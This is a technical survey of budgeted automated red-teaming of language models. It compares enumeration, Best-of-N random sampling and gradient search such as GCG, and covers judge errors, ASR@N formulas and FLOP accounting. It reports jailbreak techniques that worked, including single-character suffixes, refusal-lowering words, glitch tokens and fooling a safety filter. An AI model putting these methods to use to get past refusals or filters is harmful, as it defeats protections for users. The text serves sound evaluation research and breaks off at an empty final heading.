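# Enumeration, random sampling and optimized search in automated red-teaming of language models under fixed budgets

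## What is being searched, and what counts as the budget?

Automated red-teaming uses a program to search for inputs on which a language model misbehaves. Developers use it before releasing a model, security teams use it on deployed products, and researchers use it to compare defences. Every such program has a limited budget of money, computing time or requests the provider will accept, so it can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. How it chooses those inputs therefore affects what it finds and how much confidence is justified when it finds nothing.

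A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A large vocabulary has about 100,000 entries. The input text is called the prompt. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. At higher settings, less likely tokens are picked more often. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ollama, a program for running open models, uses 0.8 by default. At that setting, sending the same prompt twice amounts to two separate trials.

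Most of the misbehaviour in this literature comes from jailbreaks and prompt injections. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's user tries to bypass restrictions on its output, such as a refusal to help with a crime. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides instructions that deserved more trust. The user may type that text, or an outsider may plant it in a web page or email that the system later reads, in which case the user is the victim.

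### The loop of search, target and judge

The search program sends an input to the target, which is the model or deployed system under test. The target returns an output, and a judge labels that output as a failure or not. Each input and its output count as one query. The program then tries new inputs, which may or may not depend on earlier results, until it finds a failure or the budget runs out.

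The choice of judge can change the measured success rate more than the search does. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and tried them on three open models. The attack's measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% with one that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 selected answers they read from one target model, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

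In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) labelled 2,000 responses by hand and compared six judges. Even the most accurate judge missed 18% of the real failures. False alarms also become more likely as a search gets longer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 100, and its mistakes are independent, about 63% of searches with 100 harmless outputs will contain at least one false "failure".

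### How large the space is

Suppose a tester fixes the request and may add tokens after it. One free token gives 100,000 possible inputs, and two give 10¹⁰. A program making 1,000 queries a second would get through the one-token set in under two minutes and the two-token set in about four months. Three tokens would take it some 30,000 years. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, give their attacker 25 tokens, which makes 100,000²⁵, or 10¹²⁵, possible strings. (They also write this as 2⁴⁵⁰, which is a slip; it is about 2⁴¹⁵.)

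Size alone doesn't make a search hard, though. If one input in 100 produces a failure, blind guessing needs about 100 tries on average, however large the space. If the share is one in 10¹², guessing is hopeless, and the tester needs a method that can tell a near miss from a distant one. Nobody knows the share in advance, which is why there are several families of search:

- **Enumeration** tests every member of a finite, stated set, such as eight fixed templates or every one-token ending. Once it finishes, that set holds nothing more to try.
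- **Random sampling** draws inputs independently from a stated distribution, for example by making small random changes to the characters of a request. It ignores earlier results, so the thousandth draw is no better informed than the first.
- **Evolutionary and local search** use a score for each input. Local search changes the current best input a little and keeps the change if the score improves, while evolutionary search keeps a population and breeds new inputs from the best scorers.
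- **Gradient-guided token search** uses the model's internal derivatives to guess which token replacements are worth testing, then measures a shortlist of them. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

"Optimized search" covers any method that uses earlier results or gradients to choose the next input. It includes attacks in which a second language model, the attacker model, rewrites a prompt based on the target's refusal.

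### Three levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the tester sees only text. NIST calls this query access and notes that it varies with how much control the user has over generation and how much the system returns. The tester may not even be able to set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model launched in October 2026. Enumeration and random sampling need only text. Local search can also run on text, but if the judge returns only yes or no, the search gets very little information about which changes are improvements.

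Output probabilities help a lot here because they give the tester a graded score, showing when a refusal was nearly an agreement. But some providers have been restricting access to them. In an OpenAI developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", but still got some from GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, parameter support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning ones.

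Full access means having the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so the tester can compute gradients as well as probabilities. Boreiko and colleagues gave full access to all five attacks they compared, though only GCG needed it. A tester without the target's weights can still run a gradient search on an open model and try the resulting strings on the target, but they may not work there.

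### The token-forcing loss

Searches with probabilities or weights rarely consult a judge at every step. They minimise a number instead. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, gives the usual definition. The tester chooses a string of k tokens, t₁ to tₖ, that the target should produce. For an input x, which here includes the system prompt and everything else the model reads, the token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability of that string:

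L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)]

If the string has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the whole string has a probability of 1 in 16 and the loss is 2.77. At 99% per token, the loss falls to 0.04. Computing this loss once is one loss evaluation, and the model generates no text for it.

In a jailbreak test, the chosen string is usually just an opening that agrees to the request, so a low loss on it doesn't guarantee that the model will go on to comply. On Gemma-7b, an open Google model, Boreiko and colleagues' strongest attack reached a high probability for the chosen token fairly quickly, but the model often refused straight afterwards. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the stock openings are unnatural for many modern models and hard to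 force. A search may therefore also end with a high loss on a model that would have complied in different words.

Prompt injection is an easier case, because the tester can choose an exact string whose appearance is itself the failure. Even then, a low loss on one prompt may not carry over to others. *Claudini* reports a test against a safety filter in which the chosen string was a complete verdict of "harmless". The best existing method reached a loss of 0.02 on the single query used for development and fooled the filter on 48% of 40 other queries. A method written by an agent only reached 0.13 on the development query but fooled the filter on 80% of the others. On those 40 queries, the loss was 0.91 for the existing method and 0.23 for the agent's, so loss ranked the two methods correctly only when it was measured on the same queries as the success rate.

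### Attack success rate at N

The usual score for a search is the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N: the share of behaviours that the search elicits at least once within N attempts each. A behaviour is one specific forbidden output or action. With n behaviours, and J(i, t) equal to 1 if the judge labels attempt t at behaviour i a failure and 0 otherwise,

ASR@N = (1/n) × Σᵢ max J(i, t), with the maximum taken over t = 1 to N.

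ASR@N is the share of behaviours for which at least one of N attempts produces a bad output, so it rises with N even if the attack doesn't improve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p = 1%, 90 attempts give about 60%. A model that produces a bad output on the first attempt for 60% of behaviours and never does for the rest could have the same ASR@90. Only the curve of ASR@N from N = 1 upwards distinguishes the two models.

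Rankings of attacks also depend on N. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 attacks with a shared limit on queries. On Llama-3.1-8B, a tree search led by an attacker model (TAP) had a higher ASR than random sampling at 5 queries (60.5% vs. 43.5%). At 100 queries, random sampling was ahead (96.0% vs. 91.5%), so ASRs reported without N can't show which of the two is stronger.

### Units of budget

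N is the number of queries to the target model, which is the easiest unit to observe. He et al. count every response the target generates as one query, including refusals and blocked responses, so a batch of ten counts as ten. This leaves out work done outside the target model. For example, in a later test with a limit of 20 queries per request, TAP made an average of about 50 calls per request to its attacker model.

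Loss evaluations are the natural unit of budget for local and gradient-guided search, where most of the work is scoring candidates whose answers nobody will read. Counting tokens takes length into account. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark that reruns published attacks, plots success against mean tokens per query, and some attacks with competitive success rates use far fewer tokens than others. Pandya and colleagues use "token budget" to mean a cap on the length of the injected text, which limits the search space but not the search effort. For a tester using a hosted model, the practical limit is money. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2.

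FLOPs, or floating-point operations, measure how much arithmetic a computation takes. The common estimate for a forward pass, in which the model processes text, is 2 × parameters × tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model processing 500 tokens uses about 7 × 10¹² FLOPs. The backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass.

The same attack can use a large budget in one unit and a tiny one in another. In the accounting of Beyer and colleagues, one GCG step takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and one 256-token answer takes 3.8 × 10¹². A standard run of 500 steps therefore uses as much compute as sampling about 43,000 answers, but the tester reads only one output from it, so a budget counted in outputs read would make GCG's share look 43,000 times smaller. On a hosted model at the Fable 5.2 price, the 43,000 answers would cost about $440 in output tokens, while GCG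 couldn't run at all.

### Why recent comparisons fix FLOPs

Boreiko and colleagues argued for including FLOPs in the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may do. Their formal rule requires every stretch of eight tokens in the input to look enough like ordinary text, as judged by a table of word-pair frequencies. They also report the total FLOPs needed to produce each attack, counting every model the attack calls, so that they can read off success at a given number of FLOPs on any hardware. Each attack kept its own stopping rule, so there was no common cut-off. Later, Beyer and colleagues cited the proposal and treated the attacker as having a fixed FLOP budget, and *Claudini* allowed each attack between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOPs, depending on the test.

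*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for measuring budgets in FLOPs. FLOPs don't depend on the graphics card or how well the code is tuned, they put gradient steps and attacker-model calls on one scale, and they convert into energy or dollars by a known factor. The study ran three attacks for ten steps each against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Randomly chosen templates succeeded on 94% of behaviours, rewriting by an attacker model on 97%, and GCG on 73%. Reaching 50% success took about 23, 39 and 400 trillion FLOPs respectively. Ten steps is a very short run for GCG, so the 73% is weaker evidence of the best it can do than the FLOP counts are of the difference in compute.

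FLOP counts also miss some of the effort behind an attack. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs, and that the count omits the effort that went into hand-written attack templates. A fixed FLOP limit can make a defence look stronger than it is. In a test on 50 requests, the same attack, adapted to each of two text filters, succeeded 62% of the time against both, but it used a median of 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs against one and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ against the other. A limit between those figures would have made the second filter seem much safer.

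He and colleagues object to measuring budgets in FLOPs for practical reasons. Nobody outside the provider knows the size of a closed model, so its FLOPs can only be guessed. Attacks that use equal FLOPs can also make very different numbers of queries, and each query risks a rate limit or a suspended account. They count queries instead and report attacker-model calls separately. This seems right for closed targets. For open models, where gradient search is an option, a query count leaves out nearly all of the computation, so FLOPs are the better basis for comparison.

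The choice of budget unit can change the best plan for the same attack. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) considers random sampling in which the tester may draw several answers to each altered prompt. If every answer uses the same share of the budget, the best plan is to draw one answer per prompt. If the budget is measured in FLOPs, a second answer to a prompt uses less of it than a first answer to a new prompt, because the model has already processed the first prompt. When processing a prompt takes as many FLOPs as generating one answer, the optimum in the study's fitted model is about four answers per prompt. When processing takes four times as many, the optimum is about nine.

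## What can exhaustive enumeration cover on a small budget?

Exhaustive enumeration works only when the budget covers every query, and the number of queries depends on more than the number of inputs. A tester who tries 100,000 one-token endings on 100 requests, and samples ten answers each time because the target's answers vary, needs 100 million queries. Every published enumeration therefore holds most things fixed. Some vary a single token or character. Others keep the text fixed and vary the settings that control how the software picks tokens. Still others list features of a request, such as its topic and language, and test the combinations.

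### One added character or word

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, added one whitespace or punctuation character to the end of a model's input and counted how often eight open models then answered 100 harmful requests. The character came after the markers that the software puts around a user's message, where an ordinary user can't write, so the test evaluates the models more than any product.

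Adding a single space raised the success rate from 3% to 100% on Vicuna-7B, from 8% to 62% on ChatGLM-6B, and from 21% to 58% on Mistral-7B. Falcon-7B reached 84%, but it had already answered 73% of the requests without the space. Llama-2-7B stayed at 0%, and Llama-3-8B rose only to 3%. The likely cause is that, in training text, a space that forms its own token usually comes before a number, so the models tended to begin a numbered list instead of a refusal. All of these models are now old. The judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, though its verdicts matched the researchers' own on 74 of 80 answers.

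To look beyond punctuation, they ran GCG with a one-token ending on Vicuna-7B for 100 steps instead of enumerating the whole vocabulary. The search kept switching between tokens, and the five it chose most often succeeded on 12% to 81% of requests, all worse than the space. At GCG's usual 512 candidates per step, 100 steps take 51,200 loss evaluations. Measuring the loss of every token in Vicuna's vocabulary once on one request would have taken only 32,000. It might not have found a better token, because the loss measured only how likely the model was to begin with one stock opening.

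Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran a much larger enumeration in November 2026. They appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, tends to refuse. Sampling the study's usual ten answers for each of the resulting 3.4 million inputs would have meant generating 34 million answers, so they generated no text. Instead, they read the model's internal state just before the answer would begin and scored each word by how far it moved that state in a direction associated with refusal.

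They then checked the scores against behaviour on a small sample by appending 40 words from across the ranking to 64 new prompts and drawing 20 answers to each. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusal was 0.92. Words from the bottom 1% of the ranking lowered the refusal rate by 16.5 percentage points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7.

The scan also found words that the researchers had not thought of, ones that name a literary or playful style, and these reliably lowered refusal. The researchers had picked 24 words by hand because they sounded reassuring, such as educational and professional terms, but none of the six groups of these words reliably lowered refusal. The ten lowest-scoring words from a second scan, on 40 other harmless prompts, cut refusals of 96 harmful prompts by 18.6 points.

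However, the two scans ranked the words quite differently (a correlation of 0.32), and the rankings for seven other models had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the Qwen3.5-4B ranking. The study enumerated words but only sampled prompts and tried one position in the prompt, so a word that looks harmless in the table could still matter in other prompts or positions.

### Every token in a vocabulary

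Vocabularies usually contain some tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data, because developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. These under-trained or "glitch" tokens can cause garbled or unrelated output. Enumeration suits them well because the vocabulary is finite and a tester can check each token simply by asking the model to repeat it.

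In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) tested 49,575 tokens of OLMo 7B, an open model, and confirmed 191 failures, where the model gave a token a probability below 1% when it should have repeated it. Training barely changes the weights that belong to a token the model never sees, so they also ranked the tokens by those weights and shortlisted the 2% that looked least trained. This shortlist of 993 tokens contained 175 of the failures (92%), which works out to about six tests per failure found, compared with 260 for the full run. However, only the full run could show that the shortlist had missed the other 16.

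The cut-off looks less safe on other models, for which only shortlist results were published. On Qwen1.5-32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 shortlisted tokens (83%) failed, so there are probably many more failures just below the cut-off.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared that ranking with a gradient-guided search on ten models. Within 1,000 tests per model, the gradient search found 612 glitch tokens on average and the ranking found 554. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking found more than the gradient search after 1,000 tests (664 vs. 568) but fewer after 2,000 (935 vs. 1,164). The order of testing matters a lot, but only when the budget is too small to test every token.

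Searching a model's entire vocabulary is often affordable. According to *GlitchProber* (2024), exhaustive search takes about 20 generated tokens per vocabulary entry. For 100,000 entries, that is two million output tokens, or about $80 at the Claude Fable 5.2 price. The bigger obstacle on a hosted model is that the tester has to know the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo took candidates from the published tokenizer for Claude 2, and some of them caused problems in Claude 2.1. None seemed to work on the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different vocabulary.

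By October 2026, a single study had tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, which range from 32,000 to 262,144 entries. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. At one query per task, this comes to about 5.5 million queries in total. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral-7B) of tokens.

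Land and Bartolo typically found severe under-training in 0.1–1% of a vocabulary. Most of the gap between their results and those of Tang and colleagues probably comes from different rules for what counts as a failure. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch even if the model can repeat and spell it but miscounts its letters, and such tokens make up 15% to 29% of their glitch totals.

Glitch tokens can also affect safety. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe. Splitting the same text into better-trained tokens reduced this to 6.1%.

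### A grid of decoding settings

A tester can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the decoding settings. Besides temperature, the usual settings are top-k, which limits the model's choice of each token to the k most likely ones, and top-p, which limits it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A random seed fixes the sequence of random choices.

Huang and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They reported that sweeping these settings on 11 open models raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to more than 95%, with about a thirtieth of the compute that gradient search needed. But a sweep over dozens of settings also draws dozens of answers, so some of that rise may come from repeated sampling.

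*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tests 876 harmful requests on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request at every combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and five seeds. This design can separate the effect of temperature from variation between seeds. Responses were labelled as refusal, partial answer or full compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Changing only the seed changed the label for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0, so much of the apparent effect of settings is ordinary variation between draws. Many changes were only between refusal and partial answer. When partial answers were counted as refusals, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

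Evidence is mixed on whether higher temperatures make models less safe. In *SafeChain* (2025), the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model fell from 30% to under 20% as temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k made little difference. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), attack success on one jailbreak benchmark also rose steeply at temperatures above 0.8. But Larsen found that compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, and suspects that the answers had become less coherent.

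Very high temperatures can make a model's output degenerate. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), OLMo-3-7B stopped fulfilling any requests on one benchmark at temperature 1.6 for this reason. A grid that includes such settings uses queries on text that could never count as a failure. It makes more sense to test several temperatures at which the model still writes properly, and only one or two values of top-p and top-k. If a hosted model rejects a temperature setting, there may be no grid to run.

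### A grid of request types

The third kind of set is a grid of descriptions. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) combined 14 safety categories, such as privacy violation, with 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques to make 420 cells. They had a language model write three prompts for each cell and ran the resulting 1,260 tests on seven models. Their baseline was 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset, 90 per category.

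On five of the seven models, at least two of the three versions of ASTRAL found more than twice as many failures as the baseline. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best version found 22% and 31% more. These gains can't all be attributed to the grid, because the model writing ASTRAL's prompts had been given examples that had already produced unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, while the baseline prompts were written without them.

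Each cell in this grid is a description that countless prompts fit, such as "a privacy request in slang that cites an expert". ASTRAL enumerated the descriptions and sampled prompts within each, trying three for this example. Full coverage of such a grid therefore means only that every description was tried.

Grids also grow quickly. Ugarte and colleagues suggest adding language as a dimension, and ten languages would turn 420 cells into 4,200. *STELLAR* (2026) uses more features, which made a full grid infeasible. It compares its evolutionary search with random sampling and a reduced grid. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) gives every method two hours rather than a fixed list of tests to complete.

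### Covering every pair

The reduced grid comes from combinatorial testing, which software engineers use when a program has too many combinations of options to test. For pairwise coverage, the tester picks a small set of tests in which every pair of options appears together at least once. Stronger versions cover every combination of three or four options, and *STELLAR* uses four.

A tester with 20 topics, 10 phrasings and 5 languages has a full grid of 1,000 cells. A pairwise design, which covers every pair of options from different lists, needs at least 200 tests, because there are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of topic and phrasing and each test covers only one of them. Here 200 tests are also enough. The tester numbers the options in each list from 0, writes one test for each topic a and phrasing b, and chooses the language whose number is the remainder when a + b is divided by 5. Each topic then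 meets each language twice and each phrasing meets each language four times, so the tests cover all 350 pairs. The same rule would cut ASTRAL's grid from 420 cells to 84.

The smaller design leaves out 800 of the 1,000 three-way combinations. If the model fails whenever a request is in Welsh, or whenever a certain topic comes with a certain phrasing, the 200 tests will include a case of it. If it fails only for one combination of topic, phrasing and language, the design has a 20% chance of including that combination. The design also loses coverage if the model refuses everything on a certain topic, because the tests on that topic then reveal nothing about the phrasings and languages they were supposed to cover.

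*RACC* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's internal features instead of written options. It counts how many pairs of safety-related features a test suite has activated together. This avoids relying on the tester's own list of styles and topics, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### Do small cases reveal most faults?

Pairwise testing is likely to work well only if one or two conditions are enough to trigger most faults. Decent evidence suggests this is true of conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure required more than six.

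Bounded-exhaustive testing tries every input up to some size limit, such as every list of up to five items, on the similar assumption that most bugs will show up in at least one small case. Software engineers call this assumption the small scope hypothesis. In *Evaluating the Small Scope Hypothesis*, Andoni, Daniliuc and colleagues (2003) planted faults in data-structure code, and exhaustive tests on small inputs caught most of them. For a language model, the equivalent is to test every one-token ending before trying any two-token ending.

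It's much less clear that the assumption holds for language models. Glitch tokens and the single space that broke Vicuna are both failures in the smallest possible case. But the space had no effect on Llama-2, and gradient-guided attacks usually need a suffix of 20 tokens or more. Another reason to expect a difference is that a bug in ordinary code often sits in one branch, which a small input can reach as well as a large one. A model's tendency to refuse depends on the whole prompt, so many small changes that have no effect individually may add up to a failure.

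To estimate what share of failures small-case enumeration should catch, researchers could repeat the count by Kuhn and colleagues on known jailbreaks, stripping each one down to the fewest features that still work and counting the features that remain. Until then, small-case enumeration is a first test that uses little of the budget, but there is little basis for predicting that share.

### Repeats per cell

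One test per cell, as assumed so far, is not enough when the target's responses are random. If a cell produces a failure 5% of the time, the probability that ten draws all miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 59 draws per cell, or 59,000 queries for the 1,000-cell grid.

The tester can't solve this by enumerating the possible answers. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, calculate that if the software picks each token from the ten most likely, a 20-token answer has 10²⁰ possible versions. Even at temperature 0, where a single draw per cell should be enough, the answer can vary. When Larsen sent each request five times at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers for 73.4% of requests and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The variation probably comes from small rounding differences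 on the graphics cards. Tang and colleagues describe their temperature-0 labels as fully reproducible, but this would need checking on the hardware they used. Testing at temperature 0 is also weak evidence about a product that runs at 0.8.

Larsen recommends three draws per request for 95% reliability when results from different temperatures are pooled, and ten for about 98%. Reliability here means agreement with the majority label over all 20 draws. That is the right measure for a benchmark score, but red-teamers look for rare bad answers, which a majority vote discards. If a request fails 5% of the time, 20 draws have a 36% chance of showing no failure. At a 1% failure rate, that chance rises to 82%.

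Larsen saw at least one compliant answer for 454 combinations of request and model, and the median expected number of queries to the first was two. This figure is bound to look low because 20 draws mostly detect the requests that models comply with often.

Repeats compete with coverage for the same queries. Suppose the tester can afford 10,000 queries on the grid of topics, phrasings and languages, and must choose between the full grid with ten draws per cell and the pairwise design with 50. The chances of seeing at least one failure are:

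| Where the failure occurs | Full grid, 10 draws per cell | Pairwise design, 50 draws per cell |
|---|---|---|
| One cell, every time | 100% | 20% |
| One cell, 5% of the time | 40% | 18% |
| One topic with one phrasing, in any language, 5% of the time | 92% | 92% |

At this budget, the pairwise design never does better than the full grid. They tie in the last row because both make 50 draws for that topic and phrasing, with the full grid spreading them over five languages and the pairwise design making them all in one.

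Pairwise coverage is useful when the budget is too small to run the full grid even once. With 200 queries, it is certain to catch a topic and phrasing that always fail together, while 200 cells picked at random would miss them about a third of the time. If they fail together only 5% of the time, both methods have about a 5% chance of catching them. Pairwise coverage therefore helps most with failures that happen nearly every time. The chance of catching rare failures depends on how many queries test the right combination, however the tester arranges them.

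## What does repeated random sampling find, and how far can its results be extrapolated?

Best-of-N sampling uses the whole budget on random variations of the same request. The tester makes small random changes to a harmful request, for example to its capitalization, and queries the target. If the answer is harmless, the tester makes new random changes to the original request and tries again, until the judge labels an answer harmful or N attempts run out. Since no attempt depends on an earlier one, they can all run in parallel.

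Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested Best-of-N sampling on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful behaviours, and read every answer that their judge flagged. Asked each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them. Sampling raised this to 41% at 100 attempts per request and 78% at 10,000. On GPT-4o, it reached 50% at 100 attempts, for about $9, and 89% at 10,000. These models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current ones from these rates. How such rates grow with the number of attempts is a more lasting question.

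Each attempt changes the prompt at random, and at temperature 1 the model's answer to the same prompt also varies. The changes to the prompt matter more. With 500 attempts, the success rate on altered requests was 3.5 to 22 times the rate on unaltered ones, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where nearly all the variation comes from the altered prompts, the final success rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

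A prompt that succeeds once often fails when it is sent again. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts another 100 times at temperature 1, the share of harmful answers ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a tester reruns a reported prompt once and gets a refusal, the original report may still be correct.

### Calculating ASR@N from stored draws

Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling each request after its first success. This saves queries but leaves at most one success per request for estimating how often attempts succeed. A tester who wants the whole curve should make the same number of draws, M, for every request and store all the results.

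Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, give the exact formula for this case. If kᵢ of the M draws for behaviour i succeeded, and there are n behaviours,

ASR@N = (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 − C(M − kᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of N stored draws that contain no success. (If fewer than N draws failed, every set contains a success and the bracket equals 1.) With 100 draws and 3 successes, the chance that ten attempts include a success is 1 − (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98), or 27%.

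The same counts give the expected number of queries to the first success, which is (M + 1)/(k + 1). The k successes divide the failed draws into k + 1 runs of equal average length, and the first success comes right after the first run. For 3 successes in 100 draws, the expected number is about 25 queries. Zhang and colleagues report the median over behaviours with at least one success. This median leaves out the hardest behaviours, so it needs to be reported with the share of behaviours that had no successes.

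### Why the draws must be different attempts

The formula can be applied to any M stored results, even if they are copies of one another. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own pipeline. One of their attacks rewrote each request by a fixed rule, so all 100 draws for a behaviour used the same prompt, and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The draws varied only because of small numerical differences in how the software batched the queries, so they were in effect one attempt recorded 100 times.

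Copied draws make a target look safer than it is, because ASR@100 is then barely higher than ASR@1. The fault was hard to see because every stored answer had come from the model. The researchers set the temperature to 1.0 for both attacks and reran all the experiments.

As a check, they now recommend counting the distinct answers for each behaviour, dividing by the number of draws, and taking the median over behaviours. This median was 0.97 to 1.00 in their main experiments. A low value is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault, since a filter that blocks 100 different prompts may return the same stock refusal each time. A high value doesn't prove that the draws were independent. If a tester chose later prompts based on earlier answers, the answers would all differ, but the draws would no longer be a random sample.

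### Why the curve flattens

The formula can't go beyond N = M, so a tester with 100 draws who wants ASR@10,000 has to extrapolate. Hughes and colleagues did this with a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N⁻ᵇ

When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of behaviours not yet elicited, so under the law this share shrinks by the same factor every time N grows tenfold. A curve through the two published points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has b ≈ 0.28 and would reach about 88% at 100,000 attempts. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted ASR@10,000 on text models with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but consistently underestimated it for models with high success rates.

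Judge errors made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at an artificial limit. The search stopped whenever the judge flagged an answer, but human reviewers later rejected some of the flagged answers. Those requests counted as failures even though most of their attempts had not been used.

A power law fits the results across behaviours, although no single behaviour follows one. If each attempt at a behaviour succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the power law to differences in p between behaviours.

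Suppose that a third of behaviours can be elicited on 10% of attempts, a third on 1% and a third on 0.1%. After 10 attempts, 75% of all behaviours remain unelicited. After 100, almost all of the easiest group has been elicited and 42% of all behaviours remain. After 1,000, almost all of the middle group has been elicited too and 12% remain. The unelicited share of each group falls quickly once there are enough attempts for its success rate, but the overall share falls slowly because harder groups remain.

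Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of behaviours with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near p = 0. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues, because the success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Every request to it succeeded within the budget, so the set had no long tail of hard behaviours.

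### The Beta-binomial law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this explanation to make a forecast in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that success rates across behaviours follow a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many behaviours have success rates close to zero.

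The density of the Beta distribution at p is pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹/B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. To get the share of behaviours that survive N attempts, multiply this density by (1 − p)ᴺ and integrate over p. The product has the same form as before with β + N in place of β, so the integral is B(α, β + N)/B(α, β), and

ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

The ratio also equals a product of N simple fractions:

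β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier attempts at that behaviour failed. For large N, the product is close to a constant times N⁻ᵅ, so α corresponds to the exponent b in the power law.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The table compares the law at those values with a set in which every behaviour has the same average success rate, 9.1%.

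| Attempts per behaviour | ASR if all behaviours are equally hard | ASR under the Beta law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.8% |

Extrapolating from the average rate alone would predict that 100 attempts elicit practically every behaviour, but under the Beta law about a quarter would still not have been elicited. After 100 failures on the same behaviour, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.4/104.4, or about 0.4%, because a behaviour that has not appeared by then is probably hard to elicit. The large-N approximation puts the share of behaviours elicited within 100 attempts at 73.2%, which is close to the exact value, but for a single attempt it gives a negative share.

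### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

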